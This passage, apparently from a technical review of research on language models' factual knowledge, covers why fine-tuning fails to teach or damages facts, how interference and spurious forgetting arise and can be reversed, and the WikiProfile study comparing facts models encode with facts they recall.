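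Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested whether it matters how unfamiliar items are distributed across kinds of fact. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on four kinds of fact from EntityQuestions, with 500 items of each, and replaced all the items of one kind with Unknown ones. Accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by 37 percent on average, compared with about 3 percent for the other three kinds. The drop was much smaller in further runs that kept some known items of the same kind in the training set. So 500 unfamiliar capitals would probably do more harm if they were the only capitals in the data than if the data also included familiar ones.

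These runs lasted only three epochs by default, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that serious harm would appear later than that. The two results are compatible, though, because Gekhman and colleagues spread the Unknown items evenly over all 12 kinds of fact. In most of their training sets, every kind therefore also had known items to counteract the Unknown ones.

### Learning speed as a sign of missing knowledge

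If a model learns unfamiliar items late, a developer could get evidence about missing knowledge by recording the epoch during fine-tuning when the model first answers each item correctly. This method needs no cut-off on the base model's score and would be most useful for items the model got wrong in the zero-shot probe. If the model learns such an item in the first epoch, along with items it clearly knew, it probably already knew the fact and got it wrong because of the prompt. If the item takes 20 epochs, it is more likely that the model lacked the fact.

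Learning speed is far from conclusive evidence of whether the model already knew a fact. The published learning curves are averages over thousands of items, and a single Unknown item may be learned early because its answer is easy to guess. A firm wrong belief or a contradictory training item could also delay learning. Speed also depends on the rest of the data. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,000 facts that it could not produce under any of several few-shot prompts. After ten epochs it had learned 98 percent of them, but only 48 percent when the training data also included ten well-known facts for every unfamiliar one, although it had seen each unfamiliar fact just as often. Learning times are therefore comparable only within one run.

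### Can fine-tuning teach a missing fact?

Xue and colleagues take the small effect of extra epochs as a sign that knowledge gaps have a certain "unlearnability" in fine-tuning. The other studies suggest that models can learn the missing knowledge, but slowly.

| Study | Model | Training | How the researchers tested the items | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | 50 epochs | Original question, exact match | All Unknown items |
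| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Until learning leveled off | Original question | About 95% of Unknown items |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 epochs | Original question, exact match | Most unfamiliar items |
| Pletenev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10 epochs | Original question after four examples | 98% of 3,000 Unknown items, or 48% with many known items added |
| Xue and colleagues | Qwen and LLaMA 2 models | 10 epochs | Rewritten as multiple choice | 64 to 70%, probably of all items |

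Training length is the obvious explanation. Ten epochs were enough for Pletenev and colleagues, but the amount of training in an epoch depends on the number of items, the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each update). With 3,000 items in batches of 16, they made about 1,900 parameter updates in ten epochs, close to the 2,400 that Gekhman and colleagues made in 50 epochs with larger batches. Pletenev and colleagues also used a learning rate 100 times higher. The share of unfamiliar items may matter too. In the run that reached only 48 percent, one item in 11 was unfamiliar. If missing facts are a similarly small minority in the data of Xue and colleagues, ten epochs might leave many of them unlearned.

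However, slow learning doesn't explain why the extra epochs helped so little. A model that was still learning unfamiliar items should have gained more than one or two points over eight epochs, unless the learning rate had become too small to have much effect.

Differences between the models are a weaker explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues saw the same pattern in models from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the models in the incomplete-learning study have 7 to 14 billion. The choice of which parameters to train can matter a great deal, though. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which process each token separately, the model learned 94 percent of the Unknown items. It learned 1 percent when they updated only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, although it still picked up the question format. Pletenev and colleagues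 used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones, and they added the new ones to the feed-forward layers. A developer who trains only attention layers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model can't learn missing facts.

The strongest candidate explanation is probably the format of the test. The four studies in which models learned most of the unfamiliar items tested the models with the same questions used in training. Xue and colleagues switched to multiple choice, where a model that can recite an answer may still pick the wrong letter. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorizing a sentence from knowing a fact, which it defines as having the information regardless of the form in which it appeared. On this reading, the models in the incomplete-learning study had memorized most of their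 answers by the second epoch, and further repetition could not help them use the facts in a new format. Training on varied documents could help them do this, which would also fit the large gains from continued pretraining.

The type of question may also contribute to the disagreement. An EntityQuestions item tests one fact and has a short answer, while a MedQA item describes a patient and may depend on several facts. But the definition of missing knowledge makes the disagreement harder to explain. P_exist = 0 includes many facts that PaLM 2-S would have partly known, and those should be easier to learn than the Unknown items in the other studies.

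Training directly on multiple-choice questions would remove the mismatch between formats, but it may create a different problem. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning or Self-aligning?* with three LLaMA 2 base models and Mistral 7B, using questions about medicine, history, engineering and law. They used few-shot prompts to find which option each base model preferred, then built three training sets of equal size. The first contained questions the model had answered correctly. The second contained questions it had answered wrongly, paired with the correct answers, and the third contained those same questions with the model's wrong answers. All three sets also included general instruction data, and training lasted three epochs.

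On new questions, the models trained on answers they already knew did best, by 11 to 15 points over those trained on corrections. Even the models trained on their own wrong answers beat those trained on corrections, by 5 to 10 points. Because these two sets contained identical questions, harder or badly written items can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning works mainly by bringing out what a model already knows, and that training it on facts that contradict its own answers does harm. However, mixtures of corrections and the model's own answers most often gave the highest scores, which resembles the advantage of MaybeKnown items over HighlyKnown ones.

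The format could account for part of this effect. In a training set made up only of corrections, the option the model prefers is always wrong. The model can lower its loss by learning to always avoid its first choice, without learning any of the facts, which would ruin its answers to new questions. Another experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers added the relevant knowledge to each question, so that the model could work out the correct answer from the prompt, average accuracy on new questions rose from 35.6 to 42.8 percent.

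Ren and colleagues tested only new questions, so their results don't show whether the models learned the corrections. Xue and colleagues could largely settle the disagreement without further training by giving the fine-tuned models the original prompts for the unlearned items and grading their free answers. If the models give most of the answers correctly, fine-tuning did teach them those answers, but they failed to carry them over to multiple choice. If the models still answer wrongly, they didn't learn the items, and a 50-epoch run would show whether those items are just slow to learn.

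## Updates that miss or damage facts

To find failed updates, a researcher has to measure what the base model knows, fine-tune it, and test the same facts again. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with five LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 base models in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. Kaplan and colleagues did it with newer models and also investigated why training damages facts.

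### Five bands of knowledge

Ye and colleagues took facts from EntityQuestions and wrote 21 sentence openings for each kind of fact, such as "Painblanc is located in" for a village in France. The base model completed each opening ten times at a temperature of 0.7. They sorted the facts into five bands by pass rate, the fraction of a fact's 210 completions that contain the right answer. Unlike SliCK's prompts, these openings include no solved examples, but finishing a sentence suits a base model better than answering a bare question.

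The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B for a single epoch on 1,920 items from one band at a time. The last column of the table gives the model's accuracy on the items it had just trained on.

| Band | Base model's pass rate | Share of facts | Training items correct afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24% | 16.6% |
| 1 | Above 0, up to 0.25 | 39% | 62.8% |
| 2 | Above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 15% | 83.4% |
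| 3 | Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 12% | 89.5% |
| 4 | Above 0.75 | 10% | 93.4% |

The fine-tuned model got 6.6 percent of the band 4 items wrong. The base model had completed those facts correctly more than 75 percent of the time, so these errors are failed updates. The fine-tuned model also got 83 percent of the band 0 items wrong, but it had trained on each only once and might just have needed more epochs.

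These figures allow a rough estimate of how common failed updates are. If a training set had the natural mix of bands and the same error rates, 52 percent of the unlearned items would come from band 0, 37 percent from band 1, and fewer than 2 percent from band 4. On one reading of Xue and colleagues' procedure, the base model reliably knew the facts in 46 percent of the unlearned items. That reading now looks even less likely, though their data, unlike a set of clean facts, may contain contradictory items.

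### More items, lower scores

On facts outside the training data, the LLaMA 3 models scored highest after training on only 240 items, whichever band the items came from. Increasing the training set from 240 to 1,920 band 0 items lowered LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy by 8.9 points. Ye and colleagues also report a drop of about 14 points, but that compares 240 items from band 2 with 1,920 from band 0, so part of it comes from the kind of item. The LLaMA 2 models also peaked and then declined, but at other training set sizes.

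The next table shows which facts training damaged. Each row is LLaMA 3 8B after training on 1,920 items from one band, and each column gives its percent accuracy on new facts from one band.

| Trained on | Band 0 | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 0 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 55.0 | 71.1 | 83.5 | 45.5 |
| Band 1 | 1.0 | 40.1 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 52.7 |
| Band 2 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 75.6 | 84.0 | 90.7 | 57.5 |
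| Band 3 | 0.6 | 27.2 | 70.3 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 55.2 |
| Band 4 | 0.6 | 24.3 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 93.2 | 53.9 |

The model scored almost ten points lower on the best-known facts after training on unknown facts than after training on band 4. Training on band 2 gave the best average, much as training on MaybeKnown items did for Gekhman and colleagues. The band 0 training set contained no known facts, and Dang and colleagues saw the most harm under that same condition.

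Ye and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models gave to the first token of the answer for band 4 test facts. The two models' probabilities were closest after fine-tuning on about 240 items. With more items the gap widened, most of all after training on bands 0 and 1, and accuracy fell as it widened.

### Undoing the largest changes

If fine-tuning moved the parameters too far, moving some of them back should help. Ye and colleagues tested this without any further training:

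1. For each parameter, take its value p before fine-tuning and s afterward, and compute the relative change, |s − p| / |p|.
2. Rank all the parameters by relative change, from largest to smallest.
3. Set the top 1 percent back to their values in the base model and leave the rest as they are.
4. Test the resulting model, then repeat with a larger percentage.

The table gives LLaMA 3 8B's average accuracy on new facts of the same kinds, after training on 1,920 items from each band. The second column is the share of the total relative change that the restoration undoes.

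| Parameters restored | Change undone | Band 0 | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 1% | 71% | 46.7 | 53.7 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 10% | 87% | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 92% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 96–97% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

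Undoing about 90 percent of the change raised accuracy for every band, and by almost ten points for band 0. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90 percent of the updates do not improve the model's knowledge.

That percentage depends heavily on measuring change in relative terms. A parameter going from 0.0001 to 0.0004 has a relative change of 3, while one going from 0.1 to 0.11 has a relative change of only 0.1, although it moved 33 times as far. The top-ranked parameters therefore probably started mostly near zero, and restoring them may undo much less than 90 percent of the actual movement. The 20 percent level is not always safe either. After training on 240 items from band 4, it lowered accuracy from 54.0 to 46.5 percent.

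With 60 percent of the parameters restored, the model answered almost nothing. Restoring all of them would recover the base model, which contained many of these facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the collapse. The model may have lost the question format, or the old and new values may no longer have worked together.

The results on the training items are the most relevant to the diagnosis. Restoring 20 percent of the parameters raised accuracy on the band 2 training items from 83.4 to 89.1 percent, a net correction of about a third of the items the model had failed to learn. Accuracy on the band 4 items rose from 93.4 to 94.9 percent. For many of these items, fine-tuning had evidently suppressed an answer that the base model could give. Accuracy on the band 0 items fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.2 percent, as expected if the model had learned those facts only through the changes that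 the restoration undid.

A developer could use the same procedure on single items. If the model answers an unlearned item correctly after some of the base model's parameters are restored, the update had failed. But Ye and colleagues report only averages and don't compare their method with restoring a random 20 percent of the parameters. The procedure also can't show whether the fine-tuned model still held the fact, because copying back the base model's values may have restored it.

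### Interference between new and old facts

In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, learning unknown facts lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on known facts outside the training data by about 15 points, from a peak of 93 percent.

Training a model on new facts might damage its recall of old ones for several reasons. The model might have limited capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Training on questions it can't answer might teach it to guess. Or the facts might interfere, because a change that stores one fact also alters the answers about subjects the model represents similarly.

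To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. In one case, the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases, but its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million places with name-like labels and by about 4 points after a million with random identifiers.

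If limited room or a habit of guessing caused the losses, they would be similar in the two cases. Interference would explain why they differ, and it should also cause intermediate losses for names partway between the two types. The researchers tested this by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like label with tokens from the random identifiers, using 10,000 facts for each type of label. They measured similarity as the cosine between the base model's internal representations of invented and real places, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction.

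| Type of label | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The type of answer made little difference. With a million name-like places, the loss was 38 to 41 points whether the countries were real, invented or random identifiers.

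A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose that a single matrix turns the representation of a subject into a score for each possible answer. One small training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

δ = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, k_j and k_h are the representations of the two subjects, u_y and u_a are the directions in which the model reads out the two answers, ū is the average of these directions under the model's current predictions, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The last factor is large when the two subjects are similar. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan as well, and when that score overtakes Italy's, the model gives the wrong country. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb46ee" has little effect on Milan. Real models store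 facts across many layers, so the formula predicts which facts will suffer more, but not by how much.

The Toledo item would probably be most at risk from new facts about other districts, or about the cities called Toledo in Spain and Ohio. A thousand new facts about product codes should harm it much less.

### Holding the model to its earlier outputs

Interference is not an unavoidable cost of learning new facts. Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced it with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it picked up the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then continued training on all the items with the loss

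L = L_task + λ · L_distill,

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and L_distill is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's token probabilities and the current model's on the training items. The weight λ was 1. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6 percent in ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the held-out known facts ended only about 2 points below the peak.

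Restricting how far the parameters could move worked much less well than self-distillation. Four such methods, including LoRA and a penalty on distance from the earlier copy, ended between 80 and 83 percent on the held-out facts, compared with 78 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 91 percent for self-distillation. The ranking of plausible answers seems to be the important part of self-distillation. Applying the distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as the full version, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

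Self-distillation also helped with ordinary instruction data. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, standard fine-tuning first raised accuracy on known facts from 82 to 87 percent, then lowered it to 80. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85 percent, the highest point of that run. The test had only 229 questions, so the gap between the two final scores is about 13 questions.

Half the facts in the main experiment were new, a far larger share than most fine-tuning data would contain. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in widely used models after instruction tuning. The losses were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models lost less.

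### One unlearned item, two causes

The table shows accuracy in percent for ordinary fine-tuning and for the runs in which Kaplan and colleagues updated only some of Qwen2.5-1.5B's parameters. "Gate and up" are two of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward layer.

| Parameters updated | Unknown training items | Known training items | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
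| Gate and up matrices only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, trained on known items only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

The attention-only run is a success for a developer who wants the model to learn the question format without new facts, but it would mislead someone diagnosing why items weren't learned. At the end of training, the model still got about 7,920 unknown and 430 known items wrong, out of 16,000 training items. The base model would fail on about 95 percent of these missed items if tested, and the tester would conclude that the knowledge was missing.

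That conclusion is true of the base model, but it is only half of the explanation. The same model learned almost all the same facts when training could change every parameter. These items went unlearned because the base model lacked the facts and the update could not store them, and fixing either problem would probably have been enough. The developer could have unfrozen the feed-forward layers. Continued pretraining of all the parameters before the attention-only run could also have worked, since that run answered 95 percent of the items whose facts the base model already had.

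None of the five causes listed by Xue and colleagues covers an update that can't store facts. The closest is too little training, but more epochs would not have helped here. Their comparison of remedies would also mislead, because extra fine-tuning would fail and continued pretraining would succeed, and they take that pattern as evidence of missing knowledge. A developer could detect the problem by adding a few dozen invented facts to the fine-tuning data. The base model can't have learned them in pretraining, so if the fine-tuned model learns none of them, the training set-up can't store new facts.

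In the attention-only run, accuracy on known facts was 94.6 percent for those in the training data and 93.1 percent for those outside it, so training on a particular fact made almost no difference. When training changed all the parameters, the figures were 99.0 and 78.0 percent. This training damaged known facts that were left out of the data, but repeating a fact in the data protected it. This is another reason to expect few unlearned items among facts the base model knew well, unless something such as a contradictory item interferes.

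The attention-only result may not hold for larger models. In a comment that seems to concern the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues report that updating whole attention layers still taught the model enough new facts to damage old ones. They prevented this only by updating one of the matrices in those layers.

### Hidden facts and lost facts

A fine-tuned model that stops answering a question correctly may still hold the fact. To show that it does, a researcher has to get the model to produce the fact without supplying it again.

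Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning erases facts by using invented biographies, whose details a model can't guess. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, fine-tuned it on questions about the same people, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. To see whether the model still held the original facts, they retrained it for one epoch on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them correctly when retrained from the 150-step point, and 96 percent when retrained from the end of the training on new people, which shows that the facts had survived almost intact.

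Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. The questions about new people had the same form, so the model can't simply have forgotten how to answer questions. Something more specific must have stopped it from connecting the old names to their answers. The bottom layers seem to matter a lot, since keeping them fixed raised final accuracy on the original people from 11 to 44 percent. Ye and colleagues found a related effect when they restored one group of layers at a time. Restoring the bottom four cut accuracy below 25 percent in four of five models, while restoring the middle layers changed little.

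Dang and colleagues identified a shift in attention as another possible obstacle. After training on new facts about people, their model attended less to the person's name in a question and more to the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored attention to the name and reduced errors on other known facts. That material did not contain the test facts, so the model must still have stored many of the answers it had been getting wrong.

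Facts that fine-tuning at first only hides can be lost if training continues. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, fine-tuned two LLaMA 2 models on instructions for ten epochs. At each epoch, they briefly trained a copy on web text like that used in pretraining, to restore its familiarity with plain text. Early in fine-tuning, this returned scores on two multiple-choice tests to the base model's level or above. After about four epochs for the 7B model and two for the 13B model, it no longer did, which the researchers call actual forgetting. The differences were only a few points. Some of the early recovery may also come from the extra web text, which the base model didn't get.

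A fact can also come back during the same training that hid it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details, such as hometowns, came from lists that did not overlap. They then trained it on new people whose details came from B's lists. Accuracy on group A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though this training included no facts about group A. After that, it slowly declined.

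Their explanation starts from what questions of one kind have in common. Early in training, every new fact pushes the model toward the new answers, and because the old questions have similar representations, their answers shift the same way. For each old fact a, Palit and colleagues split the change in the answer scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t).

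Here c(t) is the average change over all old facts of the same kind, and v_a(t) is the part specific to fact a. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The shared shift c(t) had hidden the old facts, while the specific changes gradually erased them. Once the model had learned the new facts one by one, the shared shift interfered with them, and training partly reversed it.

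Palit and colleagues then tried this on OLMo 2 1B, using real facts that the model could answer before fine-tuning as the old facts. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, accuracy on the old facts again collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, it never recovered. The researchers suggest that the type of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't reverse it. However, the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the test used only one small model.

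Even so, most of the old facts in the product run were still in the model. A matrix of parameter changes can be written as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, called singular components. Subtracting the largest component from each matrix let the model recall most of the old facts again, while subtracting a random pattern of equal size had no effect. One component per matrix is far too small to store that many facts, so this is better evidence that they survived than copying back a fifth of the base model's parameters. The subtraction also lowered accuracy on the new facts.

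*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite repair, keeping the largest components and discarding the small ones. It targets a different kind of damage, such as the loss of mathematical ability in a model fine-tuned on medicine. The right repair may depend on whether training pushed many answers in one direction or scattered small errors across the parameters.

Shared shifts probably don't account for most forgetting in ordinary models. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) compared 14 base models with versions fine-tuned on instructions or further pretrained on a new subject. All the retrained versions had become worse at predicting web text. A fixed bonus or penalty for each token recovered less than 10 percent of the loss. Adding a temperature adjustment raised this to at most 36 percent, but the same correction recovered 29 percent in a simulation where the damage was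 random. A single correction for all text would miss a shift that affects questions about hometowns one way and questions about employers another, so facts may be hidden in ways this method can't detect. But the corrections recovered almost nothing in the models further pretrained on mathematics, which had lost the most.

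## Stored facts that a plain question does not bring out

A model can store a fact and still fail to give it when asked, even if no later training has hidden it. Calderon and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing what models produce in the middle of a Wikipedia passage with what they produce in answer to bare questions. The strongest models tested produced nearly all the facts in the passages, but could not reliably give between a quarter and a third of them when asked directly. If base models behave in the same way, many recall failures will look like missing knowledge in a zero-shot probe.

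### Any success in context, every success without it

One fact in the study concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band. According to its Wikipedia article, three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it "along with bassist" Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject of the fact because it comes first in the text, and Paterson is the object.

To test whether a model has encoded the fact, the researchers give it the article up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. In a second version, they end the same passage with a question about the bassist's name, because a model trained as an assistant may otherwise continue it with a true sentence that leaves out the fact.

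Four questions, given without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two are direct questions, whose answer is Paterson, and two are reverse questions, whose answer is the band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.

The model answers each question q eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The score is g(q) = c/(c + i), where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Answers that are too general or beside the point do not count. The two definitions are:

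- A fact is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage.
- A fact is known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it.

The standards differ because storing a fact is different from knowing it. A model that keeps writing "Bobby Paterson" in the right place has probably stored the name, even if it fails the other version of the test. But one correct answer to a plain question could depend on a lucky wording. A model that really knows who formed the band should be able to answer whether the question names the band or the person.

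This difference in standards can produce apparent recall failures by itself. If the passage makes no difference and a model has a 50 percent chance of getting each answer right on all six questions, it has a 36 percent chance of getting at least five of eight answers right on any one question. Its chance of doing so is 59 percent (1 − 0.64²) on at least one of the two passage questions, but less than 2 percent (0.36⁴) on all four bare questions. The fact would often count as encoded but not known, although the model is equally accurate with and without the passage.

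Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis with higher cut-offs, up to 0.99, which in effect allows no wrong answers. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, so they were not just answering correctly about half the time in context. The bias may matter more for smaller models, which probably have more facts that they only partly know.

Both tests use only a model's answers, not its internal activations, so they also work on commercial models.

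### The WikiProfile benchmark

The researchers built their benchmark, WikiProfile, from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini picked out 33,709 names, dates and other details for which the preceding text allowed only one answer but didn't make it easy to guess. About 12,000 of these passed three further checks. The researchers took 5,000 of them, wrote the questions with Gemini, and dropped any fact if a Google search turned up several possible answers to one of its questions. After a manual review of the most suspicious cases, 2,150 facts remained. Each has ten questions, the six described above plus multiple-choice versions of the four bare ones.

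Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without reasoning (text that a model writes before its answer, called "thinking" in the study). They gave about 4.5 million answers in total. The Gemini and GPT-5 models are specially trained to reason, while the GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 models reasoned only because they were prompted to. The encoding results use only answers without reasoning, since a model that reasons might work out a fact it had not stored.

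### Five profiles of a fact

Combining the two tests gives five profiles. The table shows what each profile would mean for the Paterson fact and what percentage of facts fit it in five of the models.

| Profile | Behavior on the Paterson fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Gives the name in the passage and answers all four questions without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
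| Recall with thinking | Gives the name in the passage but needs reasoning to answer all four questions | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Gives the name in the passage but fails at least one question even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | Fails in the passage and fails at least one question even with reasoning | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 35.3 | 85.2 |
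| Inference without encoding | Fails in the passage but answers all four questions with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

For less than 0.5 percent of facts, a model failed in the passage but then answered all four questions without reasoning. The researchers treat these cases as noise.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts, and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 percent. With reasoning, these shares fell to 11 and 12 percent.

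The Gemma models are closer in size to the ones in the fine-tuning studies. Encoding failures fell from 85 percent in the 1B model to 23 percent in the 27B model, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. Of the facts that each model could not produce without reasoning, the 1B model had encoded 14 percent, the 12B model 53 percent, and GPT-5 88 percent. A failure on the bare questions was therefore strong evidence of missing knowledge in the 1B model and weak evidence in GPT-5. In the 12B model, which is the size that Xue and colleagues fine-tuned, a fact the model failed to produce was about as likely to be encoded as missing.

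But these figures overstate the problem for a zero-shot probe, which usually tests a fact in only one direction. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35 percent of its encoded facts when it had to answer all four questions, but 17 percent when only the direct questions counted.

### Rare facts

The researchers compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. GPT-5 encoded 98.4 percent of the popular facts and 90.7 percent of the obscure ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 77.8 percent of the popular ones but only 52.9 percent of the obscure ones. Most of the obscure facts that GPT-5 failed to recall directly were therefore encoded but hard to recall, whereas earlier researchers had generally attributed errors on rare facts to models' limited capacity.

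The pattern did not hold in the Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, where the gap in recall was not substantially larger than the gap in encoding. A small base model that can't name the capital of Toledo District may well lack the fact, as the usual explanation suggests. Page views are also only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text, and Calderon and colleagues expect a direct measure to make the pattern clearer.

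### Reversed questions

In 2023, researchers described a "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. WikiProfile shows the same weakness in 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 83.0 percent of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74.0 percent. But in multiple choice, it did better on the reverse questions, at 90.7 percent against 86.0. In that format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four.

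Calderon and colleagues distinguish recall, producing a fact without outside cues, from recognition, picking it out from alternatives. They conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. They also checked whether their choice of facts had biased the comparison, since the encoding test has the same answer as the direct questions. The result held when they included facts that were not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

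But recognition is easier, and a model can sometimes succeed by elimination. The options for the Paterson question are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A model that knows Grant and Kerr were in Friends Again can rule them out, because the question asks who joined the former members of that band. In the reverse version, one option is Friends Again, which the question already excludes.

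Recognition may also be an early stage of learning. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, using ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the answer. With too little training, they judged well above chance but produced almost no correct answers. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. So a model that recognizes a reversed answer may have learned the reverse link only weakly, and might need more exposure.

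The incomplete-learning test also relies on recognition, which can be a poor predictor of what a model will produce. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a learned answer with a new one, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both as true.

### What reasoning recovers

Models specially trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it added 26 points on obscure facts and 16 on popular ones, and it narrowed the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

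Calderon and colleagues weigh three explanations. The first is that reasoning makes answers more varied, so at least one of eight is more likely to be correct. But reasoning also increased the number of questions these models answered correctly nearly every time, which variety can't explain. The second is that a model infers the answer from other facts. This is harder to rule out, because a model that lacks one fact about a band probably lacks the related facts too, so inference would also work better for encoded facts. The researchers favor the third explanation, that reasoning makes facts easier to recall, mainly because each question depends on a single fact and leaves little to work out.

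Experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash support this view. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 45.7 percent without reasoning to 55.4 percent, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The researchers then listed the related facts from the model's real reasoning, removed statements that gave the answer, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning across repeated attempts, so the related facts apparently act as cues. Invented facts can also mislead the model, since wrong final answers were more common when its reasoning contained them.

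The recovery rates could probably be higher. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They found that, by default, the models do not reason about stored facts as well as they can, and proposed reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning.

A tester can't simply apply this method to a base model. When told to reason, the Gemma models with at least 4 billion parameters, which had no special training in reasoning, answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently. A base model would probably respond similarly, and its score on a strict cut-off might fall.

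### Could the passage give the answer away?

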